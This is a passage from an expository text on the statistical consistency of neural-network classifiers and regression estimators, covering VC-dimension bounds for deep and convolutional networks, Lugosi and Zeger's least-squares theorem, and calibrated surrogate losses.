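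8 n^(V_k) exp(−n(ε + r_k)²/32) ≤ 8 e^(−V_k) exp(−nε²/32).

The penalty cancels the factor n^(V_k), and the remaining terms have a finite sum over k. For every k, the chosen classifier's expected excess risk is therefore at most a constant times √(V_k log n / n) plus the approximation error of C_k. In the middle-third example, k = 2 gives a bound of order √(log n / n). For the schedule k_n = √n, the bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4) √(log n).

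Using an upper bound in place of V_k preserves consistency, but the rule then needs more data before it picks a larger network. In the middle-third example, one unit leaves a training error of about 1/3 and two units leave none, so the rule picks two units once r_2 − r_1 is below 1/3. With the general bound 2w log₂(ew), that happens at about 19,000 examples. With one input, however, k threshold units produce classifiers that change label at most k times, and the class of such classifiers has VC dimension exactly k + 1. With V_k = k + 1, the rule picks two units after about 180 examples.

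Buescher and Kumar proposed a method in 1996 that does not require knowing the VC dimensions. It splits the sample into a part of size m and the rest. For each labelling of the m points that some network can produce, it keeps the smallest network that produces it, then chooses the candidate with the fewest errors on the rest of the sample. If the classes are nested, each has finite VC dimension, and their approximation error tends to zero, this rule is universally strongly consistent when m/log n → ∞ and m/n → 0. The known error bounds for it are weaker than those for the penalty method.

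### Deep networks

In a deep network, the weights of one layer multiply those of the next, which increases the number of labellings. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, counted them for networks with W weights in L layers, including the output layer. For rectifiers the count is

S(n) ≤ (4enL)^(LW) whenever n ≥ LW.

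The exponent comes from counting sign patterns layer by layer, with the n inputs fixed and the weights varying. The sum entering a first-layer unit is linear in the weights, and the rectifier either passes it on or replaces it with zero. The signs of these sums divide the space of weights into regions, and within a region each first-layer unit stays either on or off for a given input. There, the sums entering the second layer are polynomials of degree two in the weights of both layers, and their signs divide the region further. At layer i the polynomials have degree i and involve all weights up to that layer. By a result that goes back to Warren, q polynomials of degree D in N ≤ q variables have at most 2(2eqD/N)^N different sign patterns. Layer i therefore adds the number of weights in layers 1 to i to the exponent, and the total is at most LW. With threshold units, a layer's output within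 a region is a fixed string of bits, so each layer adds only the number of its own weights and the exponent is W at any depth.

Putting the rectifier count into the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality and repeating the proof above gives a theorem for deep networks. The minimiser of the training error over rectifier networks with W_n weights and L_n layers is universally strongly consistent if the approximation error vanishes and

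W_n L_n log n / n → 0.

With one hidden layer, this is the condition of Farago and Lugosi again. The same argument covers other activations made of finitely many pieces:

| Activation | Order of the VC dimension | Sufficient growth condition |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise constant (threshold) | W log W | W log n / n → 0 |
| Piecewise linear (rectifier) | between WL log(W/L) and WL log W | WL log n / n → 0 |
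| Piecewise polynomial, degree two or more | at most WL² + WL log W | WL(L + log n) / n → 0 |

The approximation error of rectifier networks of width d + 1 vanishes as their depth grows. For d = 10, such a network has about 132 weights per layer, so W is about 132L and the condition WL log n / n → 0 becomes L_n² log n / n → 0. A depth of n^(1/3) satisfies this, but a depth of √n does not. At n = 10,000, a depth of n^(1/3) is about 22 layers, and WL log n / n is about 59. With this choice of depth, it falls below 1 only beyond 30 billion examples. For the shallow threshold network with √n units, the analogous quantity w log n / n falls below 1 at about 13,000 examples.

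Depth can increase the VC dimension itself, not just the bound obtained by counting. Bartlett and colleagues show this by constructing networks that store many labels in a single weight. Suppose each input names a row and a column in a table of 0/1 labels with 1,000 rows and 100 columns. The network stores the 100 labels of each row as the binary digits of one weight. Its first layer selects the weight for the row, and later layers extract the digits one at a time and output the one in the right column. By their formulas, a network with 4,202 weights and 503 layers can reproduce every possible table, so its VC dimension is at least 100,000. Each of the 1,000 weights that store labels needs 100 binary digits of precision, more than standard computer arithmetic stores.

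### Convolutional and very wide networks

A convolutional network slides a short filter along its input, so many connections share the same few weights. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Consistency of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved strong universal consistency for rectifier networks built only from such layers. The layers pad their input with zeros, so a filter with s + 1 weights makes each layer s units wider than the one before. Zhou (2018), in *Universality of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, had shown that these padded networks can approximate every continuous function if 2 ≤ s ≤ d and depth is unlimited. Without padding, the layers shrink below width d + 1 and the networks cannot approximate every continuous function.

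The theorem concerns the minimiser of the average squared error, not of the number of errors, and it clips the minimiser's output to the interval [−M_n, M_n]. It assumes that X lies in a bounded closed set and that E Y² is finite. The estimator is strongly consistent for all such distributions if L_n → ∞, M_n → ∞ and, for some θ between 0 and 1/2, both M_n² n^(−θ) → 0 and

M_n⁴ L_n² (L_n + d) log L_n log(M_n² n) / n^(1−2θ) → 0.

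For example, M_n = log n and L_n = n^α with any α < 1/3 grow slowly enough. The network has of order L(Ls + d) weights, because every unit has its own constant term, and multiplying by the depth L gives the factor L²(L + d) up to a constant. The condition is thus the one for deep rectifier networks, with extra factors for clipping and unbounded responses. The theorem does not require bounded weights. It also gives a consistent classifier for 0/1 labels, because the clipped output then approaches η in mean square.

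The paper's simulations provide little evidence about this limit. The target is sin‖x‖/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, and the inputs have 30, 100 or 1,000 coordinates drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. With 30 coordinates, ‖x‖ is typically about 32, so the target rarely exceeds 0.04 in absolute value, and always predicting 0 gives a root mean squared error of about 0.02. The reported test error fell and then levelled off as the sample grew to 10,000, but the error of an estimator that learned only to output values near zero would do the same.

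Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, state a theorem for networks with width or depth at least n, far beyond these growth conditions. Inputs lie in the unit cube, and the classifier minimises the logistic loss over networks with at most a constant times n nonzero weights, each bounded in absolute value by some increasing function of n. This classifier fits every training label, and the theorem states that it is universally strongly consistent.

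The proof has a gap at the step where, for large n, the smallest training error among all networks with risk at least L* + ε is claimed to stay above the risk of a nearly optimal network. The example with slabs contradicts this. The slabs can be approximated by a rectifier network, which then has risk close to 3/4 and no training errors, while the nearly optimal network has risk close to 1/4. The theorem may still be true, because the logistic loss also depends on how large the outputs are and so differs among networks that fit every label.

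### Activations with infinite VC dimension

The growth conditions above all rely on a finite VC dimension, and a smooth, increasing activation does not guarantee one. Macintyre and Sontag constructed a counterexample in 1993, which Krzyzak and colleagues reproduce. Up to shifting and scaling, the activation is

τ(u) = 3 arctan u + cos u / (1 + u²).

It is bounded and infinitely differentiable. It always increases, because its derivative is at least 1/(1 + u²). A plot looks like an ordinary S-shaped curve with slight ripples. Now add two units with opposite input weights. The arctangents cancel, leaving

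τ(ax) + τ(−ax) = 2 cos(ax) / (1 + a²x²),

which has the sign of cos(ax). Take the points 1, 4, 16 and so on, up to 4^(m−1), and any labels for them. Write a = 2πt, where the i-th digit of t in base 4 is 0 if the i-th label is 1, and 2 if it is 0. Multiplying t by 4^(i−1) moves that digit to the front, so the fractional part of the product is below 1/4 in one case and between 1/2 and 3/4 in the other. The cosine is positive in the first range and negative in the second, as required. One adjustable number thus labels any quantity of points in every possible way, and a network with two hidden units has infinite VC dimension.

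Even without ripples, a continuous, increasing S-shaped activation that is convex to the left of zero and concave to the right can give infinite VC dimension with eight or more units. The logistic function gives finite VC dimension, which Karpinski and Macintyre showed in 1994 to be at most of order k²w² for k hidden units and w weights. For fixed d this bound is of order k⁴, so k_n⁴ log n / n → 0 suffices for consistency. This is a stronger condition than k_n log n / n → 0, which suffices for threshold units.

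With τ, a classifier that minimises the number of training errors can be inconsistent however slowly k_n grows. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], and let Y = 1 with probability 1/4 independently of X. With probability one, the training inputs are linearly independent over the rationals, so by a theorem of Kronecker there are arbitrarily large values of a for which the signs of cos(aX_i) match all the labels. Two units are therefore enough to classify every training point correctly. For large a, the resulting classifier predicts 1 on about half of the interval, so its error probability is close to 1/2, while L* is 1/4.

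According to Blumer and co-workers, if a class has infinite VC dimension, then for every sample size n and every training method, there is a distribution for which the error probability exceeds the best in the class by at least a fixed constant. This distribution may change with n, so a method can still be consistent for every fixed distribution. Krzyzak and colleagues give a bump-shaped unit for which even two-unit networks have infinite VC dimension. They prove that networks of these units are nevertheless strongly universally consistent if training minimises the squared error under a slowly growing bound on the output weights.

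## Least-squares regression estimators with bounded output weights

In classification each prediction is either right or wrong, so changing one of the n training examples changes the training error by at most 1/n. In regression the responses and the network's outputs can both be arbitrarily large, so the loss can be too, but the inequalities used in the classification proofs require bounded losses.

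Large responses make the training average unstable. Suppose that |Y| exceeds t with probability t^(−3) for every t ≥ 1, so that E Y² = 3. A sample of 10,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a response larger than 100 in absolute value, which alone would add more than 1 to the average of the squares.

A network can have large outputs where there are no training points. If X is uniform on [0, 1] and n = 10,000, the widest gap between neighbouring inputs is about 0.0009. Two threshold units can add a spike of height h inside this gap without changing the training error. If the network was correct there, its mean squared error rises by about 0.0009 h², which is 9 for h = 100. In classification, the same spike would raise the error probability by at most its width, 0.0009. Without a limit on h, the largest difference between training error and true error over the class is infinite,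 however large the sample.

### The theorem

Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger solved both problems in *Nonparametric Estimation via Empirical Risk Minimization* (1995). Their networks have one hidden layer of k = k_n units, and the constant c_0 and output weights c_1, ..., c_k satisfy |c_0| + |c_1| + ... + |c_k| ≤ β_n. The activation σ can be any sigmoid that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling, including one with jumps. The inner weights a_i and b_i can take any values. For a fixed p ≥ 1, the estimator f_n is the network in this class with the smallest average of |f(X_i) − Y_i|^p over the training data. If

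k_n → ∞, β_n → ∞ and k_n β_n^(2p) log(k_n β_n) / n → 0,

then E|f_n(X) − Y|^p, with f_n held fixed, tends in probability to the lowest value any function can reach, for every distribution with E|Y|^p finite. If in addition β_n^(2p) / n^(1−δ) → 0 for some δ > 0, the convergence holds with probability one.

For p = 2 the best function is the regression function m, so the theorem gives universal consistency under squared loss. For p = 1 the best function is the conditional median of Y.

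### Truncating the response

The approximation error tends to zero by a standard argument. Every fixed network belongs to the class once k_n and β_n exceed the size and weights it uses, and by Hornik's density theorem some network comes arbitrarily close to m in mean square. Unbounded responses complicate the estimation error, but Lugosi and Zeger's first theorem reduces them to bounded ones. If the largest gap between training error and true error over the class tends to zero whenever Y is bounded, then the estimation error tends to zero for every Y with E|Y|^p finite.

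The proof for p = 2 works with root mean squared errors, which obey the triangle inequality. Let Y^L be the response clipped to the interval [−L, L], and let T_L be the root mean square of Y − Y^L. The argument compares f_n with any other network f in the class:

1. Replacing Y by Y^L changes the true error of f_n by at most T_L.
2. Since Y^L is bounded, the training error of f_n on the clipped responses differs from its true error on them by an amount that tends to zero.
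3. Putting the original responses back changes the training error by at most the sample version of T_L, which tends to T_L by the law of large numbers.
4. On the original training data, f_n does at least as well as f.
5. Steps 3, 2 and 1, in reverse, lead from the training error of f to its true error and add another 2T_L.

The root mean squared error of f_n therefore exceeds the best in the class by at most 4T_L plus a term that tends to zero. This holds for every L, and T_L tends to zero as L grows because E Y² is finite. In the heavy-tailed example T_L = 1/√L, so 4T_L is 0.1 when L = 1,600.

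The clipping happens only in the proof. The estimator uses the original responses, and the statistician never has to choose L.

### From one unit to the whole network

Now let |Y| ≤ L, and take n large enough that β_n ≥ L. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, every network in the class has outputs between −β_n and β_n, so its squared error on any example is at most 4β_n². Pollard's inequality states that for losses between 0 and B,

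P{ largest gap > ε } ≤ 8 E[N] exp(−nε² / (128 B²)).

N is the covering number of the losses, the smallest number of loss functions needed so that every loss in the class is within ε/8 of one of them in average absolute difference on the n training points. It has the same role as the shatter coefficient for classifiers. With B = 4β_n², the exponent is −nε²/(2048 β_n⁴). For general p, the loss is at most (2β_n)^p, and squaring this gives the factor β_n^(2p) in the theorem.

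To bound N, the proof moves from losses to networks and from networks to single units. For two networks f and g,

(f − y)² − (g − y)² = (f − g)(f + g − 2y),

which is at most 4β_n |f − g| in absolute value. It is therefore enough to cover the networks to within r = ε/(32β_n).

Replacing each hidden unit by one within r/(2β_n) of it, on average over the data, changes the network's output by at most r/2 on average, because the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most β_n. Rounding each of the k + 1 output weights to a grid, with an error of at most r/(2(k + 1)) each, changes the output by at most another r/2. If N hidden units and M grid values are enough for these two steps, then N^k M^(k+1) networks are enough to approximate every network in the class to within r on average.

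The single units σ(a·x + b), whose inner weights are unrestricted, still have to be covered. Because σ is nondecreasing, σ(a·x + b) exceeds a level t exactly when a·x + b passes a threshold s that depends on t but not on a or b. A point (x, t) therefore lies below the graph of a unit exactly when (x, s) lies on one side of a hyperplane in d + 1 dimensions. Half-spaces in d + 1 dimensions have VC dimension d + 2, so the regions below the graphs of the units have VC dimension at most d + 2. If the regions below the graphs of a class of functions between 0 and 1 have VC dimension V, the covering number of the class at tolerance u is less than 3(3e/u)^(2V) when u is small.

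Multiplying everything together gives

N ≤ (C β_n² (k_n + 1) / ε)^((2d+5)k_n + 1),

with a constant C below 1,000. Each unit contributes 2(d + 2) to the exponent and its output weight contributes 1, as does c_0. For fixed d and ε, the logarithm of this bound is negligible beside nε²/(2048 β_n⁴) if k_n β_n⁴ log(k_n β_n)/n → 0. Pollard's bound then tends to zero, which proves convergence in probability.

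For convergence with probability one, the bounds must also have a finite sum over n, so that the Borel–Cantelli lemma applies. The extra condition ensures this by keeping the exponent above a multiple of n^δ. The first condition alone also makes the sum finite. If β_n⁴ ≤ √n, the exponent is at least of order √n. If β_n⁴ > √n, then log(k_n β_n) is at least (log n)/8, and the first condition implies that n/β_n⁴ grows faster than log n.

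### Why the sigmoid can be arbitrary

Halbert White (1990), in *Connectionist Nonparametric Regression*, had already proved consistency for networks that grow with the sample. The proof assumed bounded data and a Lipschitz activation (one with bounded slope), and it limited both the inner and the output weights. Under these assumptions, a small change in the inner weights a_i changes the unit's output by a small amount everywhere, so a fine enough grid of weights covers the class. This fails for threshold units, because an arbitrarily small change in a_i can switch the output from 0 to 1 at a point near the hyperplane. Mielniczuk and Tyrcha (1993), in *Consistency of Multilayer Perceptron Regression Estimators*, extended mean-square consistency to arbitrary sigmoids. Lugosi and Zeger allowed both arbitrary sigmoids and arbitrary distributions.

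The covering argument counts the sets of data points that can lie below a unit's graph. It doesn't depend on how much the unit's output changes when its weights change, so it works as well for a steep sigmoid as for a flat one.

The rippled activation τ of Macintyre and Sontag, with which two units can match the signs of any labels, shows what the bound on output weights achieves. Rescaled to rise from 0 to 1, τ becomes the sigmoid σ(u) = 1/2 + τ(u)/(3π), to which the regression theorem applies. The combination that produced the matching signs is

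σ(ax) + σ(−ax) − 1 = 2 cos(ax) / (3π(1 + a²x²)).

At ax = 100 this is at most 0.00002 in absolute value. Producing an output of 1/2 from it requires two output weights of about 23,600 each and a constant as large. The limit β_n = log n allows a total of 9.2 at n = 10,000. Matching random labels also requires very large values of a. For 20 points there are about a million sign patterns, so a suitable a is typically in the millions, and the ripples are then around a trillionth of the height of the sigmoid. With the output weights limited, the signs are still right, but the squared error hardly improves.

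σ need not be monotone either. In *Radial Basis Function Networks and Complexity Regularization in Function Learning*, Krzyżak and Linder used covering numbers computed on the random sample to allow activations of bounded variation, which have finite total rise and fall and can be written as the difference of two increasing functions. They also dropped some earlier constraints on the parameters and used a complexity penalty to choose the network.

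### The condition at real sample sizes

The choices k_n = √n and β_n = log n satisfy the theorem's conditions for every p. The table gives k_n β_n^(2p) log(k_n β_n)/n for these choices, without constants.

| n | k_n | β_n | p = 2 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1,000 | 13.8 | 347 | 1.8 |
| 10^12 | 10^6 | 27.6 | 10 | 0.013 |
| 10^18 | 10^9 | 41.4 | 0.07 | 0.00004 |

For squared loss the expression tends to zero, but at a million examples it is still in the hundreds. With constants included and ten inputs, the bound above gives no guarantee of an estimation error of 0.1 until n exceeds 10^33, compared with 24 trillion for the threshold classifiers with √n units. Most of the difference comes from β_n⁴, which is about 33 million at n = 10^33.

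Much of this is a defect of the proof method, as a simpler setting shows. Hamers and Kohler (2006), in *Nonasymptotic bounds on the L2 error of neural network regression estimates*, assume that |Y| ≤ L with L ≥ 1 and that X takes only K different values. They use K − 1 hidden units, limit each output weight to 2L in absolute value, and clip the fitted network to [−L, L]. These limits still let the network fit any K heights between −L and L, because some direction a gives the K points different values of a·x, and a staircase along that direction needs only K − 1 jumps, none larger than 2L.

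Their covering argument bounds the expected squared distance from m by

101 L² (2d + 5) log(48 e L² n³) · K / n

for every n. With L = 1, d = 10 and K = 100, this falls below 0.1 at about 155 million examples. But on input values that occur in the sample, the fitted network simply reproduces the average response, and on the others it is wrong by at most 2L. Using this, Hamers and Kohler obtain the bound (4L²/e + 2L²)K/n for the same estimator, which falls below 0.1 at about 3,500 examples. The covering argument thus overstates the sample needed by a factor of more than 40,000. The direct argument depends on inputs that repeat, so it does not extend to a continuous X.

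A different set of assumptions removes one source of the loss. In Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotic properties of neural network sieve estimators*, the inputs are fixed points in a bounded closed set, and each response is f_0(x_i) plus independent noise, where f_0 is continuous. The noise has the same distribution at every point, with variance σ² and slightly more than two finite moments. The networks use the logistic activation, with r_n units, output weights of absolute sum at most V_n, and bounded inner weights. The least-squares fit converges in probability to f_0, in mean square over the design points, if

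r_n V_n² log(r_n V_n) / n → 0

for fixed d. The power of the weight bound is 2 where Lugosi and Zeger need 4. With fixed inputs, the squared distance between f and f_0 at the design points is not random, and the only term that must be controlled uniformly is the average of noise times f(x_i) − f_0(x_i). This term grows in proportion to V_n, whereas the squared loss grows like V_n². For the choices in the table the expression equals the one in the p = 1 column, 1.8 at a million examples.

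If every output weight stays below a constant, then V_n grows like r_n, which can grow at any rate slower than (n/log n)^(1/3). This result is not universal because it excludes discontinuous targets and most 0/1 labels, since the variance of those labels, η(x)(1 − η(x)), changes with x. It also covers the error only at the design points.

### Radial basis networks

In a radial basis network, each unit responds to the distance between x and a centre c_i. Krzyzak and colleagues used units K((x − c_i)ᵀ A_i (x − c_i)), where A_i is a positive matrix that sets the shape of the unit's region and K is a bounded, left-continuous, decreasing function that is integrable over R^d. Their proof follows Lugosi and Zeger's, including the truncation, but uses ellipsoids instead of half-spaces. Since K is decreasing, a unit exceeds a level t when the quadratic expression in x is below a threshold, and the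 points where this happens form an ellipsoid.

One difference affects the growth rate. The constraint is w_0² + ... + w_k² ≤ b_n, on the sum of squares of the output weights. If |K| ≤ 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then allows outputs as large as √(b_n(k_n + 1)). The estimator is consistent in probability for every distribution with E Y² finite if k_n and b_n tend to infinity and

k_n³ b_n² log(k_n² b_n²) / n → 0.

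The estimator is strongly consistent if also k_n/n^δ → ∞ for some δ > 0. Substituting β_n² = b_n(k_n + 1) into Lugosi and Zeger's condition gives the growth condition here, up to constants. This condition is stronger because the limit on the outputs is weaker, not because of the shape of the units. It rules out k_n = √n, since k_n³/n alone would then equal √n.

### Deep least-squares estimators

For rectifier networks, bounding the last layer's weights does not bound the output, because the units are unbounded. The usual remedy is to leave the weights unconstrained, minimise the squared error, and then clip the fitted function to [−β_n, β_n]. The truncation argument still works because, once β_n ≥ L, clipping the output cannot move it further from a response clipped to [−L, L]. The clipped function therefore fits the clipped training responses at least as well as the original. The comparison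 network f can be any fixed network, clipped or not, and its training error converges to its expected value by the law of large numbers.

The unit-by-unit covering gives way to a count for the whole network. The region below the graph of a network is itself the region where a network with one extra input, t, has a positive output. The bounds of Bartlett and colleagues for deep rectifier networks with W weights and L layers therefore apply, and its VC dimension is at most of order WL log W. Pollard's inequality then yields universal strong consistency for the exact minimiser if β_n → ∞, the growing classes eventually contain networks arbitrarily close to every m, and

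β_n⁴ W_n L_n log W_n log β_n / n → 0.

This is the deep classification condition with an extra factor of order β_n⁴ log β_n for the squared loss. The theorem by Lin and colleagues for convolutional networks has the same structure, with M_n as the clipping level. Work on deep networks under smoothness assumptions has also dropped weight bounds, and Shen and colleagues cite two papers by Farrell and co-workers as examples.

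### What the minimiser requires of training

All these estimators are defined as exact minimisers, but a minimiser does not always exist. Suppose the data have one input, and all responses are 0 to the left of some point and 1 to its right. A single logistic unit centred at that point fits better as it becomes steeper, but its error never reaches zero. If the inner weights are restricted to a bounded closed set, as in the networks of Shen and colleagues, the class is compact and a minimiser exists for each n.

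The theorems still hold if the training error of f_n exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount that tends to zero, because step 4 of the truncation argument still works. Such a network is hard to find, however. Hamers and Kohler observe that exact minimisation over networks is usually impossible in applications, and that backpropagation, the steepest-descent method used instead, usually ends in a local minimum that need not be the global one. If training stops at a poor local minimum, the training error stays above the global minimum by a fixed amount, and neither the bound on the output weights nor the growth condition can correct for that.

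## From an estimated posterior to a classifier

Farago and Lugosi's theorem requires a network with the fewest training errors, but practitioners rarely train networks by minimising the error count. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count's gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use it. They instead minimise a surrogate loss, most often squared or logistic loss. Minimising either one gives an estimate of the posterior η, and the plug-in classifier predicts 1 where that estimate is at least one half.

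### The plug-in inequality

Let p(x) be any estimate of η(x), and let g be its plug-in classifier. Where g disagrees with the Bayes classifier, p and η lie on opposite sides of one half, so |2η − 1| is at most 2|p − η|. Therefore

L(g) − L* ≤ 2 E|p(X) − η(X)| ≤ 2 √(E(p(X) − η(X))²).

The square root appears because an average absolute value never exceeds the corresponding root mean square. Neither step restricts the distribution, so a universally consistent estimator of η gives a universally consistent classifier. The least-squares networks of Lugosi and Zeger are such estimators when the labels are 0 and 1.

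The factor 2 cannot be reduced. If η is 0.57 everywhere and p is just below 0.5, the classifier always predicts 0 instead of 1, and its excess risk is 0.14, while the distance between p and η is just over 0.07. Usually the inequality is much looser. In the example with η(x) = x, the estimate p(x) = x − 0.1 moves the threshold to 0.6 and adds 0.01 to the error probability, while the bound is 0.2.

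A good classifier does not need a good estimate of η. Suppose η is 0.99 on half of the inputs and 0.01 on the other half, and the estimate p is 0.51 and 0.49 respectively. The plug-in classifier is then the Bayes classifier, although p is wrong by 0.48 everywhere. A doctor using it would make the best possible diagnoses, but could not tell a nearly certain illness from one that is about as likely as not.

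For a fixed distribution, the excess risk even becomes negligible compared with the root mean square error r of p as r tends to zero. To see this, pick a small δ and split the points where g is wrong by whether η is within δ of one half. Where η is further away, |p − η| exceeds δ and is therefore at most (p − η)²/δ, so these points add at most 2r²/δ to the excess risk. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the others add at most 2r √P{0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ δ}. Dividing by r gives

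(L(g) − L*)/r ≤ 2r/δ + 2 √P{0 < |η(X) − ½| ≤ δ},

and both terms vanish if first r and then δ goes to zero. The speed depends on how often η is close to one half. As Ko and Huo note, the ratio can fall as slowly as any given sequence for a suitable distribution and estimator, so no universal rate improves on the plug-in inequality. Faster rates require assumptions about the noise near one half.

### Why the posterior minimises squared and logistic loss

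For squared loss with 0/1 labels, the excess risk is the mean squared distance from η, so η minimises the risk. An excess risk of 0.01 means a root mean square distance from η of 0.1 and an excess error probability of at most 0.2.

For logistic loss, the network's output f(x) can be any real number, and the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns it into a probability. The loss is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0, with natural logarithms. At a point with posterior η, the average loss and its derivative in p are

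−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p) and (p − η) / (p(1 − p)).

The derivative is negative for p < η and positive for p > η, so the minimum is at p = η. The best output is therefore f = log(η/(1 − η)), the log-odds of label 1, which is about 2.2 for η = 0.9. This output is positive exactly when η exceeds one half, so predicting 1 where f ≥ 0 is the plug-in rule. If η is 0 or 1, no finite output attains the minimum, and the loss keeps falling as f goes to −∞ or +∞, respectively.

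### From logistic risk to error probability

The excess logistic loss at a point is the integral of the derivative above from η to p. Since t(1 − t) is never more than ¼, the derivative at t is at least 4|t − η| in absolute value, and the integral is at least 2(p − η)². This is Pinsker's inequality for two outcomes, and the integral itself is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities. Averaging over X and then applying the plug-in inequality gives the chain that Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, use to turn their theorem on gradient descent into a statement about classification:

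excess logistic risk ≥ 2 E(p(X) − η(X))² ≥ ½ (L(g) − L*)².

If the excess logistic risk is 0.01, the mean squared posterior error is at most 0.005, so its root is at most 0.071 and the excess error probability is at most about 0.14. The case with η = 0.57 and p just below 0.5 nearly reaches this limit, with an excess logistic risk of 0.0098 and an excess error probability of 0.14. To guarantee an excess error probability of at most 0.01 in this way, the excess logistic risk must be at most 0.00005.

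On other distributions, one of the two inequalities can be much looser than the other. With η(x) = x, the lowest possible logistic risk is ½. A network with p = ½ everywhere has logistic risk log 2, so its excess logistic risk is 0.193, and twice its mean squared posterior error is nearly as large, at 0.167. The network predicts 1 everywhere, which gives an error probability ¼ above the minimum, and half the square of this excess is only 0.031.

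The chain starts from the excess risk, which the learner cannot observe. A logistic risk of 0.51 on fresh data corresponds to an excess risk of 0.01 in this example, but it would correspond to an excess risk of 0.51 if the labels had no noise.

A large excess logistic risk also does not imply a bad classifier. If η = 0.9 and p = 0.999, the predicted class is the more likely one, but the excess logistic loss is 0.37. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that networks trained on logistic loss often predict probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Such a network can classify well, but its probabilities do not converge to η.

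### Calibrated losses

The same approach works for many other losses. Write the labels as −1 and 1, so that the product α of label and output is positive when the output has the right sign. A surrogate loss is then a function φ(α), and an output a at a point with posterior η has average loss

C(a) = η φ(a) + (1 − η) φ(−a).

Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, bounded the excess error probability by a power of the excess surrogate risk for a range of convex losses. For logistic loss, the bound is the square root of twice the excess surrogate risk, as in the chain above. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, identified the weakest condition on φ under which any such bound exists. They call φ classification-calibrated if, for every η other than one half, the lowest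 average loss among outputs of the wrong sign (or zero) is strictly higher than the lowest average loss overall.

For every non-negative φ they construct a function ψ such that, for every distribution and every f,

ψ(L(g) − L*) ≤ excess surrogate risk of f,

where g predicts by the sign of f. No larger function ψ would do. The loss φ is calibrated exactly when ψ(θ) > 0 for every θ > 0, and also exactly when, for every distribution, convergence of the surrogate risk to its minimum forces L(g) to converge to L*.

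A convex φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 with φ′(0) < 0. The "if" part holds because the derivative of C at 0 is (2η − 1) φ′(0). When η > ½, this is negative, so a small positive output has a lower average loss than the output 0, and because C is convex, no negative output does. The case η < ½ is symmetric. For a convex calibrated loss, ψ(θ) is the excess loss of the output 0 at a point with η = (1 + θ)/2.

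| Loss | φ(α) | Best output | ψ(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (1 − α)² | 2η − 1 | θ² |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−α)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | at least θ²/2 |
| Exponential | e^(−α) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) |
| Hinge | max(1 − α, 0) | 1 if η > ½, −1 if η < ½ | θ |

The hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise, has the strongest bound, under which an excess hinge risk of 0.01 means at most 0.01 of excess error. But the output that minimises the expected hinge loss is 1 for both η = 0.51 and η = 0.99, so it does not estimate the posterior, which Zhang considers a serious drawback. With squared, logistic or exponential loss, one can recover η from the minimising output.

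A loss φ with a kink at zero can fail to be calibrated, even if it is convex. Bartlett and colleagues give the example φ(α) = e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0, which is strictly convex and decreasing. For every η between 1/3 and 2/3, an output of 0 minimizes the expected loss. At η = 0.6, an output just below 0 has almost the lowest possible expected loss but the wrong sign, so the surrogate risk can converge to its minimum while the excess error stays at 0.2.

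A loss does not have to be convex to be calibrated either. For example, 1 − tanh(α) is calibrated, with ψ(θ) = θ, but not convex. People prefer convex losses because they make the training problem convex when f is linear in its parameters, as in boosting and support vector machines. A network's output is not linear in its inner weights, so training it on logistic loss is still a non-convex problem.

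Calibration also concerns only the ordinary error probability. The adversarial risk counts an error whenever a small perturbation of x can make the prediction wrong. For this risk, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* (2025) gives a sufficient condition for consistency, which is that the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is below φ(0) for some α. No convex loss meets this condition, because convexity makes that average at least φ(0).

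### Several classes

With K classes, let η_k(x) be the probability of class k given x. The network has K outputs f_1, ..., f_K, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + ... + e^(f_K)).

The loss is −log p_k when the true class is k. Its excess risk is again the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the risk is smallest when p_k = η_k for every k. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence at x is at least D(x)²/2, where D(x) is the sum of |p_k − η_k| over the classes.

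The classifier predicts the class with the largest p_k. Suppose it picks class j where class i has the highest true probability. Then p_i ≤ p_j, so

η_i − η_j ≤ (η_i − p_i) + (p_j − η_j) ≤ D(x).

The excess error probability is therefore at most E D(X), which is at most the square root of twice the excess softmax loss. An excess loss of 0.01 again limits the excess error to about 0.14, for any number of classes.

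Binary losses do not always extend so easily to several classes. One could train a separate support vector machine to recognise each class and choose the class with the highest output. Zhang points out in *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods* (2004) that this fails where no class has a probability above one half. With probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, an output of −1 minimises the expected hinge loss for every class, so the outputs do not distinguish them. Separate logistic classifiers avoid this because the three probabilities can be calculated from their outputs. Zhang also gives general conditions for consistency with several classes and shows that minimising some of the losses gives estimates of the class probabilities.

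### Surrogate losses in a fixed class

All these inequalities compare a classifier's risk with the Bayes risk L*, not with the risk of the best classifier in the class. If the class is too small to contain good estimates of η, the minimiser of the surrogate can classify far worse than the minimiser of training errors.

Let X have one coordinate and take three values:

| X | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
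| −100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.495 |

The best linear classifier predicts 1 for X > 0 and errs only at −100, with probability 0.01. Least squares with unlimited data fits a linear function ax + b whose slope a is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Here E XY = 0.495 − 1 = −0.505, E X = −1 and E Y = 0.505, so the covariance is zero, because the point at −100 cancels the contribution of all the others. The fitted function is therefore 0.505 everywhere, and its plug-in classifier always predicts 1 and errs with probability 0.495.

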